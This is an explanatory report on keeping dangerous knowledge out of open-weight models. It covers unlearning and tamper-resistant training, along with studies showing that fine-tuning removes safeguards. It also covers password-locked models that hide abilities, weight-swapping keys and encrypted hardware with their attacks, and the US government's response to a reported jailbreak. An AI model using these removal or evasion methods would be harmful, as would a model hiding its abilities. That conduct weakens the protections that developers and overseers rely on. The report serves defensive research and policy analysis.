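Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would much rather remove knowledge from a finished one. Unlearning methods fine-tune the model to do badly on a dangerous subject and as well as before on everything else.

In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, the developer trains the model to produce activations unlike its usual ones on dangerous text and to keep its usual activations on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well before anyone tampered with the models, though circuit breaking was slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

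They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed biology. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions did not change, but the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge. It can't have learned the answers from unrelated articles, so it must still have had them after circuit breaking.

A likely reason is that training changes a model only as much as the training goals require. The weights that store facts about viruses also help with other subjects, so erasing the facts would make the model worse at those subjects, which the second goal penalizes. Leaving the facts in place and interfering with how the model uses them is easier. In a 2023 study, Jain and colleagues called such a change a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning, even on something harmless, can remove the wrapper.

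Casper and colleagues write that fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Researchers who develop defenses often report that they resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defenses, the best last only several hundred steps. The methods that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

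O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the dangerous knowledge with falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the scientific papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the altered papers to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Training on the fake papers may have given the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

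### Training against a simulated attack

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for the fine-tuning that an attacker will do later. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, retrains it on harmful examples as an attacker would, and checks how it behaves. The developer then adjusts the original model so that a copy attacked in the same way would behave better, and repeats the process many times. In simplified form, training tries to minimize

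total loss = L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack. L is low when the model to be released is safe and useful. R is a penalty for what the developer doesn't want to see after the attack, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

Most methods of this kind make R high when the attacked copy gives harmful answers, which rewards a model for staying safe. Others are designed to make the model self-destruct, so they make R high when the attacked copy still works. CTRAP, for example, trains the model so that after a harmful update it answers even ordinary questions with only an error message. The attacker would then have a model that no longer refuses requests but is useless.

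Designing a model to self-destruct when fine-tuned on harmful data is clever, but the attacker still has the original file and can try again more gently. This design could also hurt honest users. A company that fine-tunes a model to recognize abusive messages has to train it on abusive messages, which might set off the self-destruction by accident.

Researchers published the first such methods for language models around 2023 and 2024. The best known, TAR, simulated many-step attacks and at first seemed to withstand long retraining. Qi and colleagues then repeated the tests of TAR and another early defense, RepNoise, with small changes such as a different random seed or prompt format. Zloczower and colleagues report that these changes overturned the original conclusions.

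### How the defenses do in independent tests

After several disputes of this kind, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test in *TAMPERBENCH*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defenses. For each pairing of model and tampering method, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Without this limit, tampering can produce a model that complies with harmful requests but answers them poorly. In one case, the model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

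Tampering worked on every model. On a scale from 0 (refuses or gives nothing useful) to 1 (fully helps with a harmful request), each model's worst result was above 0.74. The tampering included fine-tuning on harmless data, which also made models more willing to help with harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to its own work may therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

TAR did slightly better than the other defenses and lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model got only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the same model without the defense. Some of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

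Hossain and colleagues also checked whether they had been unfair to defenses designed for milder attacks by tuning two of them against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. One defense, Booster, then cut the harmfulness of an attacked model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither defense kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82. The defenses therefore help mainly against attackers who stop early.

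Zloczower and colleagues studied this by changing only how long the attacker trains. They applied six defenses to four open-weight models, retrained each at three different speeds, and measured harmfulness 21 times during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on the same scale, although the smallest was 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

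The averages don't show some of the differences. The table shows four runs at the fastest setting. General ability is the average share of correct answers on four standard tests.

| Model and defense | Harmfulness after the attack | General ability at release | General ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
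| Qwen3 with VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | No higher than 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model collapse, but here the attacker got a very harmful model and lost only about seven points of general ability. VAA was the only defense that held throughout on any model, and it did so only on Zephyr, where the defended model was much weaker from the start (0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defense). On Qwen3, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the attack also badly damaged the model. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact figures could change in repeat runs.

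### Simulating longer attacks

These defenses may fail partly because their simulated attacks are short. If the developer has to simulate a new attack before every small adjustment, an attack of several hundred steps makes training extremely slow. Real attackers can use more steps than the simulation did.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive method called PATCHER. It runs a simulated attack of 300 steps and records how much each weight changed. It then adds these changes to the model during the next 1,000 steps of defensive training, instead of simulating a new attack each time. Half of the loss measures whether the model gives safe answers with the changes added, and the other half measures whether it does so without them. The cycle runs 15 times and takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety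 training.

In the main test, the researchers retrained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful examples. The version with ordinary safety training then gave fully harmful answers to 56.0% of the dangerous requests in one set, compared with 18.2% for the PATCHER version. On two other sets, PATCHER cut the rate by a little more than half. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on all three sets.

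This is a real improvement, but PATCHER worked less well when the harmful examples came from a different source than those in its simulations. In the worst case, the rate fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and simulating attacks much longer than 300 steps helped little more. Zloczower and colleagues did not test PATCHER.

All three studies measure whether a model will answer harmful requests, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. If a developer has both trained the model to refuse and filtered its training data, an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to help. The weak results for tamper-resistant training are therefore a stronger reason to filter data than to give up on protecting open weights. AISI also ranks the choice of training data and audits with full access to the model as the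 two most important measures for open-weight models.

### Facts the model can look up

A model trained without information about a virus can still use that information when it is included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when given the relevant abstract along with the question.

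Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstract, every defense failed, alone or in combination.

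The test probably overstates what an attacker would gain. The researchers supplied the right abstract with each question and wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer from it. A person who already has the right paper needs little help from a model. Planning a real project requires finding dozens of papers, noticing which ones contradict each other, and working out what they omit. Human experts are better than novices at searching the literature in their own field, and models that know a field may likewise be better at searching its literature than models that don't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

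The answer also depends on how well the model reasons. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and were not trained to compete with the leading models of their time. A much stronger model might combine the papers well without training on the subject, or infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter let through.

### What relearning costs

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) interprets the *Deep Ignorance* result less favorably than *Deep Ignorance* does. It treats the 10,000 steps as enough fine-tuning to restore the lost performance, and estimates that such a run costs about $50 in computing. Even if full recovery took ten times as much fine-tuning, most criminals could afford it.

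An attacker who had to assemble the training text from scratch would pay much more than O'Brien and colleagues, who used an existing collection. They point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they think good data on truly dangerous subjects could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. This is a plausible obstacle for a lone amateur, who might not recognize good data anyway, but not for a government.

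The obstacle disappears if the data is already public, as Maiwald and colleagues showed with protein language models. These models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, and researchers use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers leave viral data out of training to make misuse harder. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

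Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins while barely affecting their predictions for other proteins. But the protection was uneven. In the largest model, most of the decline in performance at predicting mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost no decline for the family that includes influenza.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, which anyone can download. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost at most $79 in computing. An attacker might not need viral data to recover part of that performance. Fine-tuning the same model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests.

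Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring the 650-million-parameter one, so larger models may be better protected. But if the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one would still cost only about $5,000 to $8,000. Nobody has tested this, and a large language model might behave quite differently.

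Only one person has to pay to restore a model's knowledge, because that person can post the new weights for everyone else to download for free. Thousands of models modified to remove refusals have already spread this way. A cost that would deter most people therefore protects the public only if it deters everyone who is able to do the work and willing to share the result.

Developers could also control access to the data. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a viral family to predict its proteins well and learned little about it from other families. If scientists kept the most dangerous new data behind access checks, it would be harder to add the missing knowledge back to a filtered model. This can't help with the large amount of data already public.

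### Why hacking is harder to remove

Virology is fairly separate from other subjects. A model can write emails, prove theorems and plan holidays without knowing how a virus enters a cell. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the training documents.

Offensive hacking has no such clear boundary. A good programmer knows that a program should check the length of its input, and so has a fair idea of what might happen if it doesn't. A developer could filter out published exploits and hacking manuals, and the model would probably know fewer techniques. But a model that can read code, run it and learn from its errors might work out many of them itself. Filtering out everything that teaches those skills would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its main customers.

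The experiments so far don't settle how much dangerous knowledge a developer could remove. Roland and colleagues separated academic writing on cybersecurity from general knowledge, but did not test practical hacking. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for data filtering.

A developer with a strong model may therefore have to treat biology and hacking differently. For biology, it can filter the training data, fine-tune the resulting model as an attacker would, and publish the weights if the model still falls short of the danger threshold. For hacking, it may not be able to get the model below the threshold without making it much less useful for programming. It would then have to choose between serving the model, publishing a weaker one, and waiting to publish until defenders have had time to fix the vulnerabilities the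 model can find.

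## Locking part of a published model with a key or hardware

A developer that filters virology out of a model denies that knowledge to vaccine researchers as well as criminals. A company that runs a model on servers it controls can avoid this by choosing which capabilities each user can access. Several research groups are trying to do something similar with published weights. Everyone would download the same file, but only people with a key or an approved chip could use the restricted part.

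### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock is a secret phrase that the user types along with the request. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked some of their models' abilities behind such a phrase. They did this to find out whether safety testers could bring out a model's hidden abilities, not to prevent misuse.

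For programming, a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to answer well when the prompt contained the password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, so users without the password saw only poor answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and math, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgment of whether each answer is right, often worked too. It did worse in math, where the locked model's answers were so poor that few could be rewarded.

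A password in the prompt is a weak lock because the published weights already contain the ability, and an attacker only has to train the model to use it without the password. Building the lock in from the start of training helps a little. In a test on tiny models, models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later, but the amount was still small.

### A key that rearranges the weights

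*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at Mila, McGill University and ServiceNow, proposes the Tiered Language Model (TLM), which has a lock that doesn't depend on the prompt. The key is a list of parts of the model to swap. People without the key run the file as downloaded, while those with it make the swaps first and get a different model built from the same numbers.

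The swaps involve about 5% of the parameters. Some exchange two neurons in different layers, along with the weights that connect them to the rest of the model. Others exchange two attention heads, the components that bring in information from elsewhere in the text.

A network with two layers of one unit each shows why this changes the result. Each layer adds its unit's output to a running number. Unit A outputs a copy of the number it receives, so its layer doubles the number. Unit B always outputs 3.

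| Arrangement | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: A, then B | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| With the key: B, then A | 5 | 8 | 16 |

Every weight has kept its value, but the network now computes 2(x + 3) instead of 2x + 3. The swap has to be between layers, because a single layer would add both units' outputs to the input, and 5 + 5 + 3 is 13 in either order.

A developer can't add this lock to a finished model, because the swaps damage it. Swapping a random 5% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to train both arrangements from the beginning.

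### Training both arrangements

In the first stage, the model learns from general text. The training software runs the text through the public arrangement and the keyed one, and calculates a prediction loss for each. It then updates the weights according to different losses:

swappable weights: keyed loss only

all other weights: ½ × public loss + ½ × keyed loss

The public arrangement also contains the swappable weights, but its errors don't change them. Training can improve the public version only through the other 95% of the weights, so it comes to depend mainly on those. This makes it less sensitive to what happens in the second stage, when the developer teaches the keyed version the restricted material. The developer freezes the 95% and adjusts only the swappable weights, to minimize

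total loss = keyed loss on restricted data + β × change in the public version

The last term is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It compares the public version's predictions for the next token before the second stage with its predictions now:

KL = sum over possible tokens of p(before) × ln[p(before) ÷ p(now)]

Suppose the public version originally gave two words a 50% chance each. If it still does, the KL divergence is 0. If the chances have moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The researchers set β to 0.1, so this change would add about 0.05 to the loss. With a smaller β, the keyed version learned the restricted material better, but the public version drifted further from its original behavior.

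The software calculates the penalty only on general text. That keeps the public version's ordinary behavior stable but doesn't directly stop it from learning restricted material, so the researchers had to test for leaks separately.

### What the key unlocked

The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text. These were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used three harmless substitutes.

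| Restricted ability | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 650 million | Steady improvement in predicting Spanish text | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Win rate above 85% | Win rate of about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Perfect recall | No correct answers |

The keyed version learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens of text, while both versions remained about equally good at English. Given the opening "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the public version produced repetitive fragments. The keyed version continued in fluent Spanish that the capital was one of the cities in the province of Madrid, but didn't name the city.

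For instruction following, another AI model judged the answers. The two win rates add up to 100%, so the judge probably compared the two versions with each other. If so, the public version won 15% of the time because the keyed version had improved, not because the public one had got worse.

Each biography gave a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The model saw three of these and had to supply the fourth. The salaries were not round numbers, which made them hard to guess.

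The researchers also trained a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish. Each level of access included the levels below it, and adding a language hardly affected the languages added earlier or the public version.

Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation. Training the keyed arrangement only every twentieth step worked almost as well and added about 5%. The public version also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to become equally good at English. If the two increases multiply, training takes about 11% more computation (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11), much less than training a second model would.

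### Trying to open the lock without the key

The researchers tested three attacks, all on the model that had memorized the biographies. In one, an attacker without the key fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies. The model soon memorized that half, but it got nothing right about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never been trained on any of the biographies also got nothing right about the other half, so the hidden facts had given the attacker no advantage.

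This looks far better than a password in the prompt, but the test was easier to pass. Facts about the invented people are unrelated, so learning one person's salary gives no clue to another's hobby, whereas a few examples of good code can bring out a general ability to program. The researchers did not test whether a small amount of Spanish would bring out the hidden Spanish, which would have been closer to what Greenblatt and colleagues did.

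The attacker did get the public version to memorize every biography they had, and no key can prevent that. Someone with a good collection of virology papers could train the public version on them in the same way. A TLM is probably no better protected against that attacker than a model with filtered training data.

In another trial, the researchers applied random portions of the key, with 100 draws for each size, to simulate an attacker who knew only part of it. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply. This is encouraging, but the researchers counted only correct answers. An attacker could track a more sensitive measure, such as the loss, which might improve earlier. The trials also did not cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model after applying part of the key.

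Finally, the researchers looked for traces of the key in the published weights. The key's neurons tended to have smaller weights than the others. When the researchers picked the neurons with the smallest weights, already knowing how many to pick, they identified the key's neurons with about 54% accuracy. An attacker would still have to work out which units to swap with each other, and even 100 units can be paired in about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways, too many to try at random. A cleverer search might not need to try them all, but the researchers say they have not tested such searches. They also have no mathematical proof that the lock is secure.

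### Encrypted weights on the user's machine

A developer can also encrypt the whole model and let it run only inside protected hardware on the user's machine. A provider can use the same technique, called confidential computing, in its own data center, but it is harder on a user's machine because the person it has to keep out owns the hardware.

In *Amulet* (2025), the user's device first proves that its secure chip is genuine, a check called remote attestation. It then downloads the encrypted weights, and the decryption key goes directly into the protected part of the chip.

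Secure chips often lack the speed or memory for a large model, so Amulet disguises the weights and runs the heavy calculations on the ordinary processor. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several published methods of disguising weights share a weakness that lets an attacker build a close copy of the model.

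*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs the entire model in the protected part of a phone-type chip, so it needs no disguises. The prototype ran models of up to 8 billion parameters. Compared with a similar unprotected system, users waited 5% to 28% longer on average for the first token, and the rest of the answer came 1% to 5% more slowly. But the system was not designed to stop physical attacks on the chip's memory, which the chip does not encrypt. A person trying to extract a dangerous model from their own phone would have plenty of time for such an attack.

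Larger systems are already on sale. In April 2025, Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models on servers in their own buildings, even without an internet connection (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). Dell, which supplies some of the servers, says the model stays encrypted from system memory to the graphics processor's memory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that the company's own processors run at 98% of normal speed with protection on.

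Physical attacks are the main weakness here too. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory connections and extracted the keys the server uses to prove it is genuine. An attacker could use such a key to pass the check and have the model's decryption key sent to an unprotected machine. Intel (2025) replied that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this type.

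Some proposals would build more control into the hardware:

- *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) would tie licensed weights to one device, so that a copied file would not run elsewhere.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chips encrypt a model during training. An oversight body would then decide whether to release the decryption key, though the laboratory that trained the model could still misuse it internally.
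- FlexHEG, a proposal that Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favors, would add a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips to enforce rules about their use. Its full version needs new chips, and older ones without it would remain in use for years.

### Keeping part of the model on a server

A developer could also publish most of the model and keep the restricted part private. With GRAM, for example, it could publish the core and run the virology module on its own server for approved users, whose access it could still withdraw.

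Running the module on the developer's server would be slow because the module works together with the core in every layer. The user's computer would have to send data to the server and wait for a reply before starting the next layer. If a model had 40 layers and each exchange took 25 milliseconds, every token would take a second, and a 500-token answer would take more than eight minutes. The developer could instead run the whole restricted model on its server, but it would then simply be offering a served model alongside an open-weight one.

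The withheld module must also be hard to replace, because an attacker could train a substitute on public virology papers or on the module's recorded inputs and outputs. This design seems to be mostly an idea so far.

A developer could also put the small withheld part in a secure chip on the user's machine, which would avoid the network delay. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a system that keeps only selected important weights in protected hardware. Without those weights, the model's accuracy falls to nearly random guessing, so the system locks the whole model rather than one ability. The paper's tests did not include large language models.

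### Whether the result is still open

Gomes defines an open-weight model as one that others can download, run and adapt without continuing to depend on a central provider. According to *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), open weights let users move the model between systems, inspect it, build on it and fine-tune it. By these standards, the public part of a TLM is open, but the restricted part is open only to people with the key.

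| Design | Progress so far | Who can inspect and retrain the restricted part | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that rearranges weights | Research models of up to 650 million parameters | Anyone with the key | No |
| Encrypted model in secure hardware | Phone-chip prototype and commercial servers | Normally only the developer | Yes, if permission can expire and nobody has extracted the weights |
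| Restricted part on a server | Mostly an idea | Only the developer | Yes |

An encrypted model on a customer's server is not open by either standard. It keeps the customer's data private, but an outside researcher could not examine how it works.

The TLM researchers object to withholding parameters because it prevents this kind of research, but their own design also limits it, though less severely. Anyone can examine every parameter in the file, but without the key, they can't see how the restricted version puts them together or test what it can do.

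### Leaked keys

Unlike the provider of a served model, who can cancel a stolen API key within minutes, the developer of a TLM can't revoke a stolen key, because the published file will always work with it. The developer can publish a new model with a new key, but anyone who has the old file and key can still use the capability that key unlocks.

Keys are also easy to steal because they are small. The TLM researchers estimate that a key for a 100-billion-parameter model could take up as little as 270 kilobytes. At 16 bits per parameter, that model's weights take up about 200 gigabytes. If outgoing data were limited to 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need more than two days to copy the weights but only about a quarter of a second to copy the key.

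An approved user can leak the key as easily as a thief can. If 500 laboratories have the key and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. One leak is enough to defeat the lock, since the recipient can post the key online.

Giving every laboratory its own key would help the developer trace a leak, but the current design supports too few keys. Each key in the three-key model rearranges a separate 5% of the parameters, so twenty keys would cover all of them.

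*Locket* (2025) avoids secret credentials because authorized users can share them. Its system checks the user's authorization and attaches small add-ons that make the model refuse requests for anything that user isn't allowed to do. This works on a provider's server, but someone with the weights could run the model without the add-ons.

Secure hardware could hide the key from the user. The whole rearranged model would have to stay inside the protected area, because anyone who saw it could compare it with the published file and identify the swaps. The developer could also make permission expire, since Gomes points out that chips can check a license offline and limit their own operation when it runs out. These protections last only until someone extracts the key or the rearranged weights from one machine.

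Nobody has yet tested a TLM with a truly dangerous capability. Until someone does, the design seems better suited to protecting commercial secrets, such as knowledge from licensed textbooks, than to restricting pathogen design. A leaked key could make a dangerous capability permanently available to anyone, which is worse than the financial loss from a leaked textbook.

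## What governments and hosting companies can restrict

A government that wants to stop people from using a served model can give an order to the company that runs it, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no single company can carry out such an order, so the government has to work through the websites that offer the weights, the companies that rent out computers to run the model, and the businesses that use it.

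### A voluntary review

The government first worried about hacking. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, David Sacks complained on a podcast that Dario Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington by telling people there that he had created a cyber weapon. Sacks conceded that the warning had some truth to it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

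On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to work with the government to choose those partners. Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, the order would apparently not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses.

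Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. The final text ruled that out, since nothing in the relevant section authorizes requiring a license to release a model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards.

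On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

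This was an unusual use of export controls. Customers of a served model receive its answers but never the model itself, and it is debatable whether that counts as an export.

The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, which turned out to be the one Amazon's researchers had reported. The worry was reasonable in principle because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a jailbreak that got past all of Fable's safeguards would give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

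Critics disputed that the jailbreak did this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

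Anthropic's tests support him. The report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same one, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who had tested Fable's safeguards, agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share. But the officials gave the company only a verbal account, so outsiders had little evidence to weigh against the critics' claims.

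Lawfare noted that a Chinese developer released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the directive. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government had trouble sustaining the restriction because people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. This argument is convincing for the flaws in Amazon's report but less so for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

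### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it started with about 20 unnamed customers. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

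OpenAI didn't think Sol had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. The company agreed to the delay as the fastest way to a general release, but objected to making such reviews routine because they keep the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

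On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before Fable, the safer one. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos but not those of Fable.

The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and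 computing power for joint research.

OpenAI had to wait a little longer to launch Sol broadly. CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Quartz (2026). The administration had cleared the broad launch by July 8, 12 days after the preview began.

### Licensing in practice

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it sells something. The executive order states that it does not create one, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's actions amount to one. Officials now decide which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company can formally refuse to take part, but OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival's best models off the market. The Foundation for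 American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank with quite different politics, reaches the same conclusion.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That denial is hard to accept because Lutnick used the word "approve." The legal basis is also thin. Before the directive, Just Security had argued that a mandatory system would need authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block a system without it. However, courts would have nothing to block if a company agreed to a government request.

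An ordinary licensing system would at least have published rules. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not release it. By mid-October, outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a favor.

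Favoritism is a concern because the administration was already in a feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about military uses of AI, and Anthropic had sued. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the directive was mostly a continuation of that feud. The restriction on OpenAI counts somewhat against this theory, since the administration had no similar feud with OpenAI. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after launching.

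The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same in June. It wants Congress to create a temporary power for this, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Such a process would be a clear improvement, because a court could then ask for the evidence that officials did not disclose in June.

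### What remains after publication

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, an order three days later would have come too late to keep them from anyone who had already downloaded them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. An authority can try to restrict these models in five places.

| Point of control | What an authority can demand | Whom it misses |
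|---|---|---|
| Publication | Tests or permission before release | Developers abroad; people who already have a copy |
| Hosting sites | Removal of a file, or checks on who downloads it | People who share copies privately or use foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | Checks on customers and monitoring of use | Anyone with enough hardware of their own |
| Business users | An end to using certain models | Criminals |
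| Licenses | Compliance with the developer's terms | Anyone the developer can't find or sue |

Publication is the strongest of these points of control, because until then one company holds the file. Even so, US export rules have restricted very little publication, because they generally don't cover freely available technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the rule excluded published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

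*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the August 2026 review framework exempts US companies' open-weight models. If so, an American developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release it can't reverse.

Requiring permission to publish would also raise a constitutional problem. In the dispute over encryption exports, a US appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That precedent may not apply to model weights because, unlike source code, they are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime.

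Export controls on open models would also have practical drawbacks. Just Security points out that developers would have to verify everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States. Foreign developers could keep publishing models, and users who lost access to American open models would probably switch to Chinese ones.

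### Hosting sites and cloud companies

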